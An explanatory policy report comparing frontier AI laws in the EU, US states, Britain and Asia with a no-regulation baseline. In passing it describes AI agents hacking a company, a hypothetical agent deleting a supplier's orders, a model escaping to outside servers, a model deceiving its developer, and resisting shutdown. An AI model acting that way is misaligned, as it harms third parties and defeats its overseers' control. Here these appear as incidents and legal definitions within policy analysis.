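# Frontier AI Regulation Compared with No Regulation: When Rules Help and When They Leave Things Worse

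## What "regulation" and "no regulation" mean here

Frontier AI regulation is law that puts duties on the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governments began to write such laws in the 2020s, and critics replied that some of them would do more harm than having no AI law at all. Judging that claim requires clear definitions, because "regulation" covers rules with little in common, and other laws still apply where there is no AI statute.

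A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) instead defines it as a highly capable model that could have abilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. Legislators need something they can measure, so bills often use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and often set the threshold at 10^26. Few companies train these models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of these frontier developers in the United States at five to ten, with costs in the hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

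Anderljung and colleagues give three reasons to single out frontier models. First, a developer may not know what a model can do until after release, since some skills appear suddenly as models grow and users keep finding new ways to elicit others. Second, determined users get around safeguards. Third, capabilities spread. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within a week people had posted its trained parameters on public websites. Much of the possible harm is also an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction. The argument gained force in the summer of 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI hacked another technology company, Hugging Face, and legislators of both parties responded with bills, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

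Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) are more doubtful in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. They examined a much-cited claim that chatbots could help a novice start a pandemic and found that browsing Wikipedia gave substantially similar pointers. They tested the claim against the chatbots of 2023, so their result can't show how much current models add to the danger. But comparing models with existing sources is the right test, because a rule on models reduces a danger only to the extent that models increase it.

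### The kinds of rule

*Disclosure* rules require developers to publish information about their models or practices. For example, California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of their training data (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

*Incident reporting* requires a developer to tell a public body what happened when something goes wrong. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has given members of Congress a draft bill that would require the largest developers to report major safety incidents to the Department of Commerce, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A duty to report is separate from a duty to investigate. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of AI systems to investigate an incident but does not specifically require them to report the result.

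In an *audit*, an outsider checks whether a developer or its model meets a standard. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of the House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, would subject frontier developers to review by independent verification organisations, private bodies that the government licenses to carry out these reviews.

*Licensing* forbids developers from training or releasing a model until a public authority gives permission. According to Guha and colleagues, Microsoft proposed in 2023 that the government license both large models and the data centres that host them. Under *registration*, a developer must file details of a model with a regulator but does not need its approval.

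*Liability* rules let people sue for harm that AI causes, or make it easier for them to win. Two bills in Congress, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the agents' developers and operators, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

*Bans* forbid either particular uses of AI or a capability regardless of its use, a distinction that *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) uses to classify laws. According to Abbott's *Should the Federal Government Regulate Artificial Intelligence?* (2024), the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that it considers an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would ban a capability. One of its criteria for superintelligence is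 the ability to continue operating when a human tries to shut the system down.

One bill often combines several of these. The FRONTIER Act includes publishing duties, incident reports and audits, and it lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a developer's work if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Unlike a licence, which would block every model until an official approves it, this emergency power allows every release unless an official objects. Anthropic's draft would make objecting even harder by requiring the Department of Commerce to persuade a federal judge that a model poses a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Much of the public debate over "AI regulation" ignores the differences between these rules, although an argument against licences may have no bearing on a duty to report accidents.

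### Rules on models, on companies and on uses

Every rule also needs a trigger, the fact that brings someone under it. Ball and Ramakrishnan separate three.

A model-based rule applies when a model has a certain technical property. California's SB 1047, which failed to become law in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a later amendment added that the training compute must cost at least $100 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that training compute is becoming a less reliable proxy for danger. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that uses extra computation to reason before it answers, could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell below the threshold.

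A use-based rule applies to AI used for a certain purpose, whatever the model. HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI decisions that materially affect a consumer's access to things such as jobs, insurance and healthcare. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that this wording is broad enough that an employer who advertises a job on social media might have had to produce an assessment for the state, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

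A company-based rule, which they prefer, applies to a firm because of the firm's own characteristics. Their sample text covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research and development. They compare banks with medicines. A bank's products can become riskier after they are sold if the bank grows careless, but a drug that has shipped doesn't change with its maker's conduct, so American law regulates banks largely as institutions and drugs one by one. A company-based rule can also reach conduct that isn't a property of any model, such as leaving a dangerous algorithmic secret open to theft. However, it misses a firm that reaches the frontier while spending less than the threshold. Anthropic's framework combines model and company triggers. It covers a developer only if its models are very large and either its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly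 AI research budget exceeds $1 billion.

### The no-regulation baseline

In this report, "no regulation" means no AI-specific law. General law, lawsuits, insurance, reputation and voluntary promises would still govern frontier AI. Abbott, who opposes a federal AI statute, points out that AI is already fully subject to general criminal and civil law. For example, those laws would apply if a shipping company rented an AI agent from a frontier developer and the agent broke into a supplier's computers and deleted its orders.

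- Under contract law, the shipping company can sue the developer for breaking the terms of the rental, though those terms may cap what it can recover.
- The supplier has no contract with the developer. In negligence it must show that the developer or the shipping company owed it a duty of reasonable care, fell short of it, and so caused the loss.
- Under product liability, the supplier can argue that the agent was a defective product, if the court accepts that software is a product.
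- Under consumer protection law, the Federal Trade Commission can act against the developer if it advertised safeguards that it did not have.
- Breaking into computers is a crime, though a prosecutor generally has to prove that some person had the guilty state of mind.

Outside the courts, an insurer may raise the developer's premiums and customers may leave. The developer may also have promised to test its agents for this behaviour. Governments can encourage such promises. The Hoover Institution notes that a June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary framework for developers to share models with federal evaluators, and ruled out interpreting the order as authorising mandatory licences.

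The baseline also includes existing agencies where they apply older statutes to AI. Guha and colleagues list eight such agencies in the United States, among them the Food and Drug Administration for medical devices and the Department of Transportation for self-driving cars. The baseline mostly lacks a duty to disclose anything to outsiders before harm occurs. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) notes that organisations may track AI failures internally but have little motivation to share them unless a rule or an incentive makes them.

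The no-regulation baseline is hypothetical for any large developer that sells in California, New York, Illinois or the EU. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by December 2026, but those three states had enacted frontier laws, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes, and the EU had its AI Act. A new statute can also remove legal protections that exist under the baseline. The FRONTIER Act has clauses that preserve generally applicable law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). If a statute instead gave every compliant developer immunity from negligence suits, a fair comparison would have to count that loss against the statute.

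### The choice of comparison

Calling a law "worse than none" compares the world with that law to a world without it, which could mean several things, including no law yet or no law ever. Abbott's answer to whether Washington should adopt comprehensive AI regulation is "no, not at this time". *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a Stanford HAI policy brief by Guha and colleagues, warns that hurried proposals may "distract, fail, or backfire" and recommends that governments first learn more about the risks, partly through incident reports. Neither position rules out a later AI law.

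People compare AI regulation with at least four alternatives. *No AI law ever* means the baseline continues indefinitely, with developers free to make or drop promises. *Voluntary promises* is the baseline at its best, where developers already do most of what the law would require. A *patchwork* is the set of other laws that would apply if this one did not pass. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) repeats a count by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, of 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. The group has an interest in a high number, and the count covers AI bills generally, so it greatly overstates how many laws bear on frontier models. *A better law later* is what the legislature might pass if it waited.

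A hypothetical disclosure law requires each frontier developer to publish a safety framework, its plan for identifying and limiting severe risks, but nobody checks the plan. If the law prevents 5 units of harm each year and its costs equal 1 unit, its net benefit is 4 units a year, or 40 over ten years. These numbers are invented, as are those for the alternatives below.

| Comparison | What happens without the disclosure law | Worth over ten years | Disclosure law's advantage |
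|---|---|---|---|
| No AI law ever | Developers publish nothing | 0 | +40 |
| Voluntary promises | Developers keep promises with four-fifths of the law's benefit and cost | 32 | +8 |
| Patchwork | State laws, which the disclosure law would override, prevent 8 a year and cost 3 | 50 | −10 |
| Better law later | An audit law starts in year three, prevents 20 a year and costs 4 | 128 | −88 |

The same law is a clear gain compared with the first row and a heavy loss compared with the last. A supporter citing one row and a critic citing the other could therefore disagree about the law while agreeing on the facts.

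The last row favors the critic by assuming that the legislature will certainly pass the audit law if it waits and certainly won't if it acts now. Let *p* be the chance of the audit law if the legislature waits, and *q* the chance if it has already passed the disclosure law. Waiting is then worth 128*p*. Acting is worth 40 + 96*q*, since the audit law, if it comes, replaces something worth 4 a year with something worth 16 for the remaining eight years. If *p* is 0.6, waiting is worth 76.8, and passing the disclosure law is better if *q* is above about 0.38. The dispute is therefore about whether a weak law makes a stronger one more likely, by building expertise and a habit of oversight, or less likely, by letting legislators consider the matter closed.

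### The four counts

The table adds every effect into one number, which nobody can do for a real law. Four kinds of effect need separate accounts.

*Safety* is higher when the expected amount of severe harm from frontier models is lower, including harm to people who have no dealings with the developer. A safety rule backfires when it leaves safety lower than it would be without the rule. *Innovation* is how fast useful models, and new uses for them, reach people. *Competition* is how easily new or smaller developers can challenge the leaders. *Correctability* is how soon anyone can discover that a model or a rule is doing damage and fix it. Utah state representative Doug Fiefia appealed to correctability when he said "Three years is a lifetime in AI" in a debate, opposing a proposed three-year federal override of state AI laws (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take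 Lead on AI Regulation*).

A licensing law can help on some counts and hurt on others. Suppose a regulator spends six months testing each frontier model before release. In the first year, it blocks a model that would have given criminals a working attack on power grids, which improves safety. In the same year, a start-up with one product and five months of cash goes bankrupt waiting for approval, while its richest rival waits without trouble, so competition suffers. The effect on correctability is mixed. The regulator sees test results it would never have seen otherwise, but if the statute itself prescribes the test, only the legislature can replace a bad one. The Stanford brief warns that licensing could also harm safety by burdening less wealthy groups that do useful safety research.

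Guha and colleagues describe a real conflict of this kind from outside frontier AI. The Privacy Act of 1974 limits the personal data that American federal agencies may hold. When a later executive order told agencies to assess whether their programmes treated racial groups equitably, twenty-one of twenty-five reported that data problems hindered the work. The Act protected privacy but made unfair treatment harder to find. A review of its effect on privacy alone would have missed this loss of correctability.

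## What the rules require in Europe, the United States, Britain and Asia

By December 2026, South Korea and China, like the European Union and the three American states, had enacted binding rules that apply to developers of general-purpose AI models. Japan had a law without penalties, and Britain had no law written specifically for frontier developers. The binding rules differ more in their thresholds and fines than in their method. Most require a developer to write down how it handles risk, publish or file the document, and report certain accidents.

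### The European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates AI mainly according to how it is used, but one chapter covers general-purpose models regardless of their use. That chapter applies to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and has two layers of duties.

Article 53 sets the first layer of rules, which applies to every general-purpose model. The developer must keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It must tell companies that build on the model what the model can and can't do. It must also adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model falls into the second layer.

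The second layer covers models with "systemic risk". Article 51 presumes this risk when training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the line, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the line. Under Article 55 the developer must then:

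- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave,
- assess and reduce the systemic risks,
- report serious incidents without undue delay, and
- protect the model against theft and tampering.

These duties are broad, and a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them detail. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Others must show compliance some other way. Under the Code's safety chapter, signatories adopt a safety framework and send the AI Office a report on each model before putting it on the market. They must also report incidents by deadlines that depend on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to someone's health. In 2025 Meta declined to sign the Code and xAI signed only the safety chapter,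 but the Act still binds both companies.

The duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now demand documents, run its own tests on a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. A 2026 amendment postponed the Act's separate duties for high-risk uses of AI.

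### California

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The act, reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines two tiers of company. A *frontier developer* has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The developer's later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a model can exceed the threshold after its first training run. A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

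Nearly all the act's duties concern "catastrophic risk", which has a narrow definition. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon,
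- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight, or
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Information that people could find elsewhere in substantially similar form doesn't count. This exclusion writes into law the comparison Guha and colleagues made between chatbots and Wikipedia. Because the harm must come from a single incident, a model that helped criminals defraud a million people separately would probably fall outside the definition, however large the total loss.

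A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, how it uses outside assessors, how it guards unreleased models against theft, and how it handles risks from models it uses only internally. The act sets no minimum standard for any of the ten. A developer could therefore comply by setting a lenient threshold for danger and keeping to it. It can also loosen the framework later, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

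Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new model, covering details such as intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part in them. They must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

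Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. Theft of a model's parameters or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about also counts. The only category that requires no actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The rented agent in the previous section broke into a supplier's computers and deleted its orders, but nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. Its developer would therefore have nothing to report unless the agent had also deceived the developer in this way.

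The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large frontier developers, so a smaller one that hides an incident breaks the law without facing this penalty. The act's whistleblower protections apply to frontier developers of every size and let employees who suffer retaliation go to court, but they cover only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents.

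SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit, but in September 2026 California passed two further laws on who could carry one out. The governor signed SB 813 on 9 September, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). It has the state set up a framework for qualifying and designating independent verification organisations, as ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* describes. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Neither account mentions requiring developers to hire an auditor or verifier. The two laws look like preparation for an audit requirement because they help to create a supply of credible auditors, which a later law, a customer or an insurer could ask developers to use.

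### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating a rewrite, which became law on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Most of it matches SB 53 almost word for word, including the two tiers, the definition of catastrophic risk and the ten subjects the framework must cover, but three differences have practical consequences.

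A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Keeping its own investigation open doesn't extend the deadline.

New York also requires large frontier developers to register. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which lists the developer's names, offices, contacts and major owners. A company that fails to file faces a fine of $1,000 a day. The registered companies share the cost of a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which administers the act.

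The third difference is that New York's office can write rules. It may require developers to report or publish more information if it finds that this would help safety and transparency. California's Department of Technology reviews the main definitions in that state's act every year but can only recommend changes to the legislature. New York can therefore fix gaps in its reporting rules faster, but it can also add to developers' burden without a legislative vote. New York's penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, again only for large frontier developers.

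Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* (2026). The law copies the two tiers, the 72-hour deadline, the disclosure statement and New York's penalties. Its main addition is an annual independent third-party audit of large frontier developers, which neither of the other two states requires, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the disclosure statement is due from 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit requirements start on 1 January 2028.

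The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no notes. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's framework and disclosure duties, describes any material departures, and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive a redacted copy.

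This audit checks whether a developer followed its own framework. Suppose the framework requires two weeks of testing before each release to see whether the model can help with biological weapons. The auditor can discover that the company tested for only four days. But if two weeks is too short to find the danger, the auditor can still report no violations, because the act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the framework is good enough.

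Illinois and California's SB 53 both require an anonymous internal channel for whistleblowers, with monthly updates to the employee. Davis Wright Tremaine also cites this requirement as a way Illinois goes beyond California, which overstates the gap between the two states. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions.

### The proposed FRONTIER Act and the White House Accord

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would impose federal duties similar to the states' and add one that no state imposes. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor it, and it went to two House committees on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but has three tiers, each of which includes the duties of the tiers below it.

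The bill would require every frontier developer to publish a transparency report for each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Its definition of an incident is broader than those in the state laws because it includes theft of a model's parameters and loss of control of a model even if nobody is hurt. The incident in which an agent deleted the supplier's orders might therefore be reportable, but the bill doesn't define "loss of control", and a developer could argue that an agent it can still switch off is under control.

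A *large* frontier developer would also publish a framework, register with the Department of Commerce and undergo an annual compliance audit like the one in Illinois. A company counts as large if, over the previous 36 months, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Unlike the state laws, the bill would have the department set minimum requirements for frameworks, which would limit how lenient a developer could make its own.

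A *very large* frontier developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the same period, would have to hire an independent verification organisation. The verifier would judge whether the developer's precautions are adequate and report to the department at least every six months. The bill defines adequate precautions as those that leave a model's anticipated benefits greater than its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. If a verifier used a simple expected-value test, a model worth $2 billion to the public would pass even with a 1% chance of causing $50 billion in damage, because the expected damage is only $500 million. The bill doesn't prescribe that calculation, so the result would depend heavily on the department's rules and the verifier's judgement.

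The department must revoke a verifier's licence if models it verified fail to meet the standard, unless the verifier identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't carry out. This gives verifiers a reason to look hard for dangers and to put their warnings in writing.

The bill's penalties are much heavier than the states' because frontier developers of any size can face up to $1 million per violation per day. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional emergency order expires after 45 days and a final order after 90. The Secretary of Commerce must justify the order at a hearing if the developer asks for one, and can renew it only with a new finding. Defying an order could cost a developer up to $10 million per violation per day.

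The bill would also limit what states can require of developers. Its prospects were uncertain at the end of 2026. Saxena reported that its Republican author, Jay Obernolte, had hoped for a committee hearing in November. On 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cited a Politico report that its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help to build new models with little human involvement. Bills that haven't passed lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so either version would probably need to be reintroduced.

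At the federal level, developers have so far made only voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, similar to what Illinois and the FRONTIER Act would require, but it is not legally enforceable.

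### Britain

Britain has no statute on frontier AI. Its government has relied on existing regulators to apply current law in their fields, and on the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models with the developers' agreement. In July 2024 a new Labour government said it would seek a law governing the developers of the most powerful models, but its September 2026 update on AI policy listed no such bill.

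The same month, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which can recommend laws but not make them, called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single AI regulator. Britain is therefore close to the no-regulation baseline, except that it has a public body, the institute, with the technical skill to test models. Developers can legally refuse to cooperate with it.

### South Korea, Japan and China

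South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell users when a product runs on generative AI, and those offering AI for high-impact purposes such as healthcare or hiring must manage its risks. Under Article 32, developers of very large models must also identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, run a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and give the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. A decree under the act sets the threshold for these duties at 10^26 operations, together with criteria on how advanced and how risky the system is. Foreign companies above certain sizes must appoint a representative in Korea.

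The largest administrative fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before imposing any. If a company breaches Article 32, the ministry first orders it to correct the problem and can fine it only if it disobeys. A frontier developer would hardly notice the cost, so the act depends on the ministry's orders and on companies' wish to stay on good terms with the ministry.

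Japan's AI Promotion Act, in full effect since 1 September 2025, mainly encourages AI research and use. It sets up a headquarters under the prime minister to plan AI policy and asks companies to cooperate with the government's measures. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and advise the companies involved. The act has no penalties or computing threshold, and it doesn't require frontier developers to file any documents.

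China's rules cover AI services open to the public and focus mainly on content. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, make providers responsible for what their systems produce and forbid output that endangers national security or undermines the state. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content.

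China's rules on human-like services, such as companion chatbots, took effect in July 2026. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 would have required providers to remind users that they were talking to a machine, prompt a break after two hours of continuous use, and have a person take over if a user threatened suicide. These requirements don't depend on training compute, so they can cover a chatbot built on a small model but not a frontier model that a laboratory uses only internally.

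### The rules compared

| Law or policy | Covers | Main duties | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | All general-purpose models; extra duties presumed above 10^25 operations | Documentation, training-data summary; above the line, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties 2 August 2025; enforcement 2 August 2026 |
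| California SB 53 | Models above 10^26; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Published framework, transparency reports, incident reports in 15 days | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Verification organisations and AI auditors | State designation framework; auditor registry | State of California | No penalty on developers identified | Signed September 2026 |
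| New York RAISE Act | As SB 53 | As SB 53, plus registration; incident reports in 72 hours | Attorney general; Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As SB 53 | As New York, plus annual compliance audit | Attorney general; emergency management agency | $1 million, then $3 million | Registration 2027; framework and audit 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Models above 10^26; tiers by revenue and AI spending | Reports; then framework, registration and audit; then licensed verifier | Department of Commerce; federal and state attorneys general | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order | Not law |
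| White House Accord | Six signatory companies | Internal controls, outside auditor, board committee | None | None | 29 September 2026 |
| Britain | No frontier statute | Voluntary testing | Existing regulators, under general law | None specific to frontier AI | None |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | AI businesses; extra duties from 10^26 | User notices; for large models, risk management reported to the ministry | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won | 22 January 2026 |
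| Japan AI Promotion Act | AI businesses generally | Cooperation with government | None with power to fine | None | 1 September 2025 |
| China's measures | Public-facing AI services | Content control, security assessment, filing, labels | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | Penalties under cybersecurity and data laws; suspension of service | August 2023; human-like services July 2026 |

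Most of these regimes are starting with disclosure and adding audits later. The three American state laws passed within ten months of one another, and only the latest requires an audit. California then turned to how auditors should qualify, and the FRONTIER Act would have some auditors judge whether a company's precautions are adequate. A European, American or Korean developer doesn't need an official's permission to train or release a frontier model. China comes closest to requiring a licence, because a provider must complete an assessment and filing before it offers certain services to the public. Elsewhere, regulators' strongest powers apply after a model exists, such as the European Commission's power to recall it. Criticism of paperwork, weak standards and poor auditors therefore applies to current laws much more directly than criticism of licences does.

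### One company under each law

Suppose an American company earned $600 million last year and has just trained a chatbot with 2 × 10^26 operations. It offers the chatbot in every place listed below, and the laws stay as they were in December 2026.

- **European Union.** The model is twenty times over the line for systemic risk. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks, appoint a representative in the EU, and meet both layers of duties. Its maximum fine is about $18 million, since 3% of its turnover is slightly more than €15 million at recent exchange rates.
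- **California.** With revenue above $500 million, it is a large frontier developer. It must publish a framework and a full transparency report, send regular summaries of its assessments of internal risk, provide an anonymous channel for safety staff, and report incidents within 15 days.
- **New York.** From January 2027 it must publish much the same documents, and can use one framework for both states if it is detailed enough. It must also file a disclosure statement, pay its share of the regulator's costs, and report incidents within 72 hours.
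- **Illinois.** It must register and pay a fee from January 2027. From January 2028 it must also publish its framework under Illinois law and hire an independent auditor every year.
- **FRONTIER Act.** It owes nothing while the bill is pending. If the bill passed as introduced, its duties would depend on its spending. If it had spent $700 million on AI development in the past 36 months, it would owe only transparency and incident reports. At $1.2 billion it would also owe a framework, registration and an annual audit. It would be far too small to need a licensed verifier.
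- **White House Accord.** It did not sign, so it has promised nothing. Had it signed, breaking the promise would carry no penalty under the accord.
- **Britain.** It owes nothing specific to frontier models. The AI Security Institute may ask to test the chatbot, and the company may refuse.
- **South Korea.** It must tell users that they are dealing with AI. If the model also meets the decree's other criteria, it must manage the model's risks and report to the ministry. It probably needs a local representative, because one of the size tests is only 10 billion won, about $7 million, in revenue from AI services.
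- **Japan.** It should cooperate with the government, which can't fine it for refusing.
- **China.** It must control and label the chatbot's output, and complete the security assessment and filing before opening the service to the public. If the chatbot acts as a companion, the rules on human-like services apply as well.

If the company broke its own framework for 30 days and a court treated this as one violation, California could fine it at most $1 million, or 0.17% of its yearly revenue. The FRONTIER Act counts each day separately, so the maximum would be $30 million, or 5% of revenue, if the company is a large developer.

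Small changes in the facts would also sharply change the company's obligations. With the same model but $450 million in revenue, it would be exempt from the framework requirement in all three states, registration in New York and Illinois, and the Illinois audit. A start-up with $60 million in revenue and $1.2 billion in AI spending over three years would have almost no obligations under the state laws, yet the FRONTIER Act would treat it as large. The state laws use revenue, which is a fair guide to whether a company can afford to comply, while the bill relies mainly on AI spending, which is probably a better guide to how dangerous the company's next model could be.

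## Whether markets, lawsuits and voluntary promises are enough

Anderljung and colleagues made an early case for regulating frontier AI in 2023. They thought that the models then in use did not appear dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely, but that the next generation might be, and that self-regulation was unlikely to give enough protection. They therefore wanted governments to set safety standards, require developers to register and report, and be able to enforce compliance. Several of them worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. They acknowledged that rules could go too far and stifle innovation.

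The argument has four premises:

- Severe harms from frontier models fall largely on third parties, who neither make nor buy the models.
- Liability can't make developers pay for those harms in full.
- Competition erodes voluntary promises.
- A regulator can know enough to improve matters.

If everyone at risk were a customer, they could protect themselves by refusing to buy unsafe models. Developers would have a financial reason to prevent harm if victims could recover all their losses in court. If developers kept their voluntary promises under competitive pressure, a law would mostly repeat those promises. However, a regulator that knew too little could write rules that fail as badly as the market does.

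### Harm to people outside the sale

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) sorts AI accidents by who gets hurt. In a product accident, the victim is a customer. For example, a firm rents a coding agent, and the agent introduces a bug that shuts down the firm's systems. The firm can cancel its contract and warn others, so the developer loses sales. In a non-product accident, the victim never dealt with the developer. Trout's example is a model that escapes to outside servers during testing and commits cybercrimes before anyone stops it. The victims have no contract to cancel. From his review of economic research, Trout concludes that market pressure helps considerably to prevent product accidents, though less where customers can't judge safety, and does far less to prevent non-product accidents.

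Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $100 million and would prevent $30 million in expected harm to customers and $300 million in expected harm to everyone else. If only the customers' losses affect its profits, the developer gains $70 million by skipping the safeguard, even though it would prevent expected harm worth more than three times its cost.

A catastrophe would also ruin the developer's reputation, but much of the damage would fall on its competitors. Trout compares this to Three Mile Island, the 1979 reactor accident that hurt the whole American nuclear industry. If an accident cost five equally large developers $100 billion in lost business between them, the careless one might bear only $20 billion of it. Reputation therefore gives each company some reason to be careful, but less than would be best for the industry as a whole.

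This premise is strong for cyberattacks and engineered diseases but weak for bad advice to a paying user, so it supports laws aimed at catastrophic harm better than it supports laws covering every defect in an AI product.

### What a lawsuit can recover

Economists call a company judgment-proof when it has too few assets to compensate the people it harms. If a firm worth $50 billion had a model that caused $1 trillion in harm, the firm would pay for only 5% of the harm even if the victims won every case and collected everything it owned.

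This also weakens the firm's reason to prevent the harm. If the chance of the disaster is 1 in 1,000 each year, the expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the firm's own expected loss is only $50 million. A safeguard that halves the chance is worth $500 million a year to the public and $25 million to the firm. If the safeguard costs $100 million a year, a firm that considers only its own losses won't buy it.

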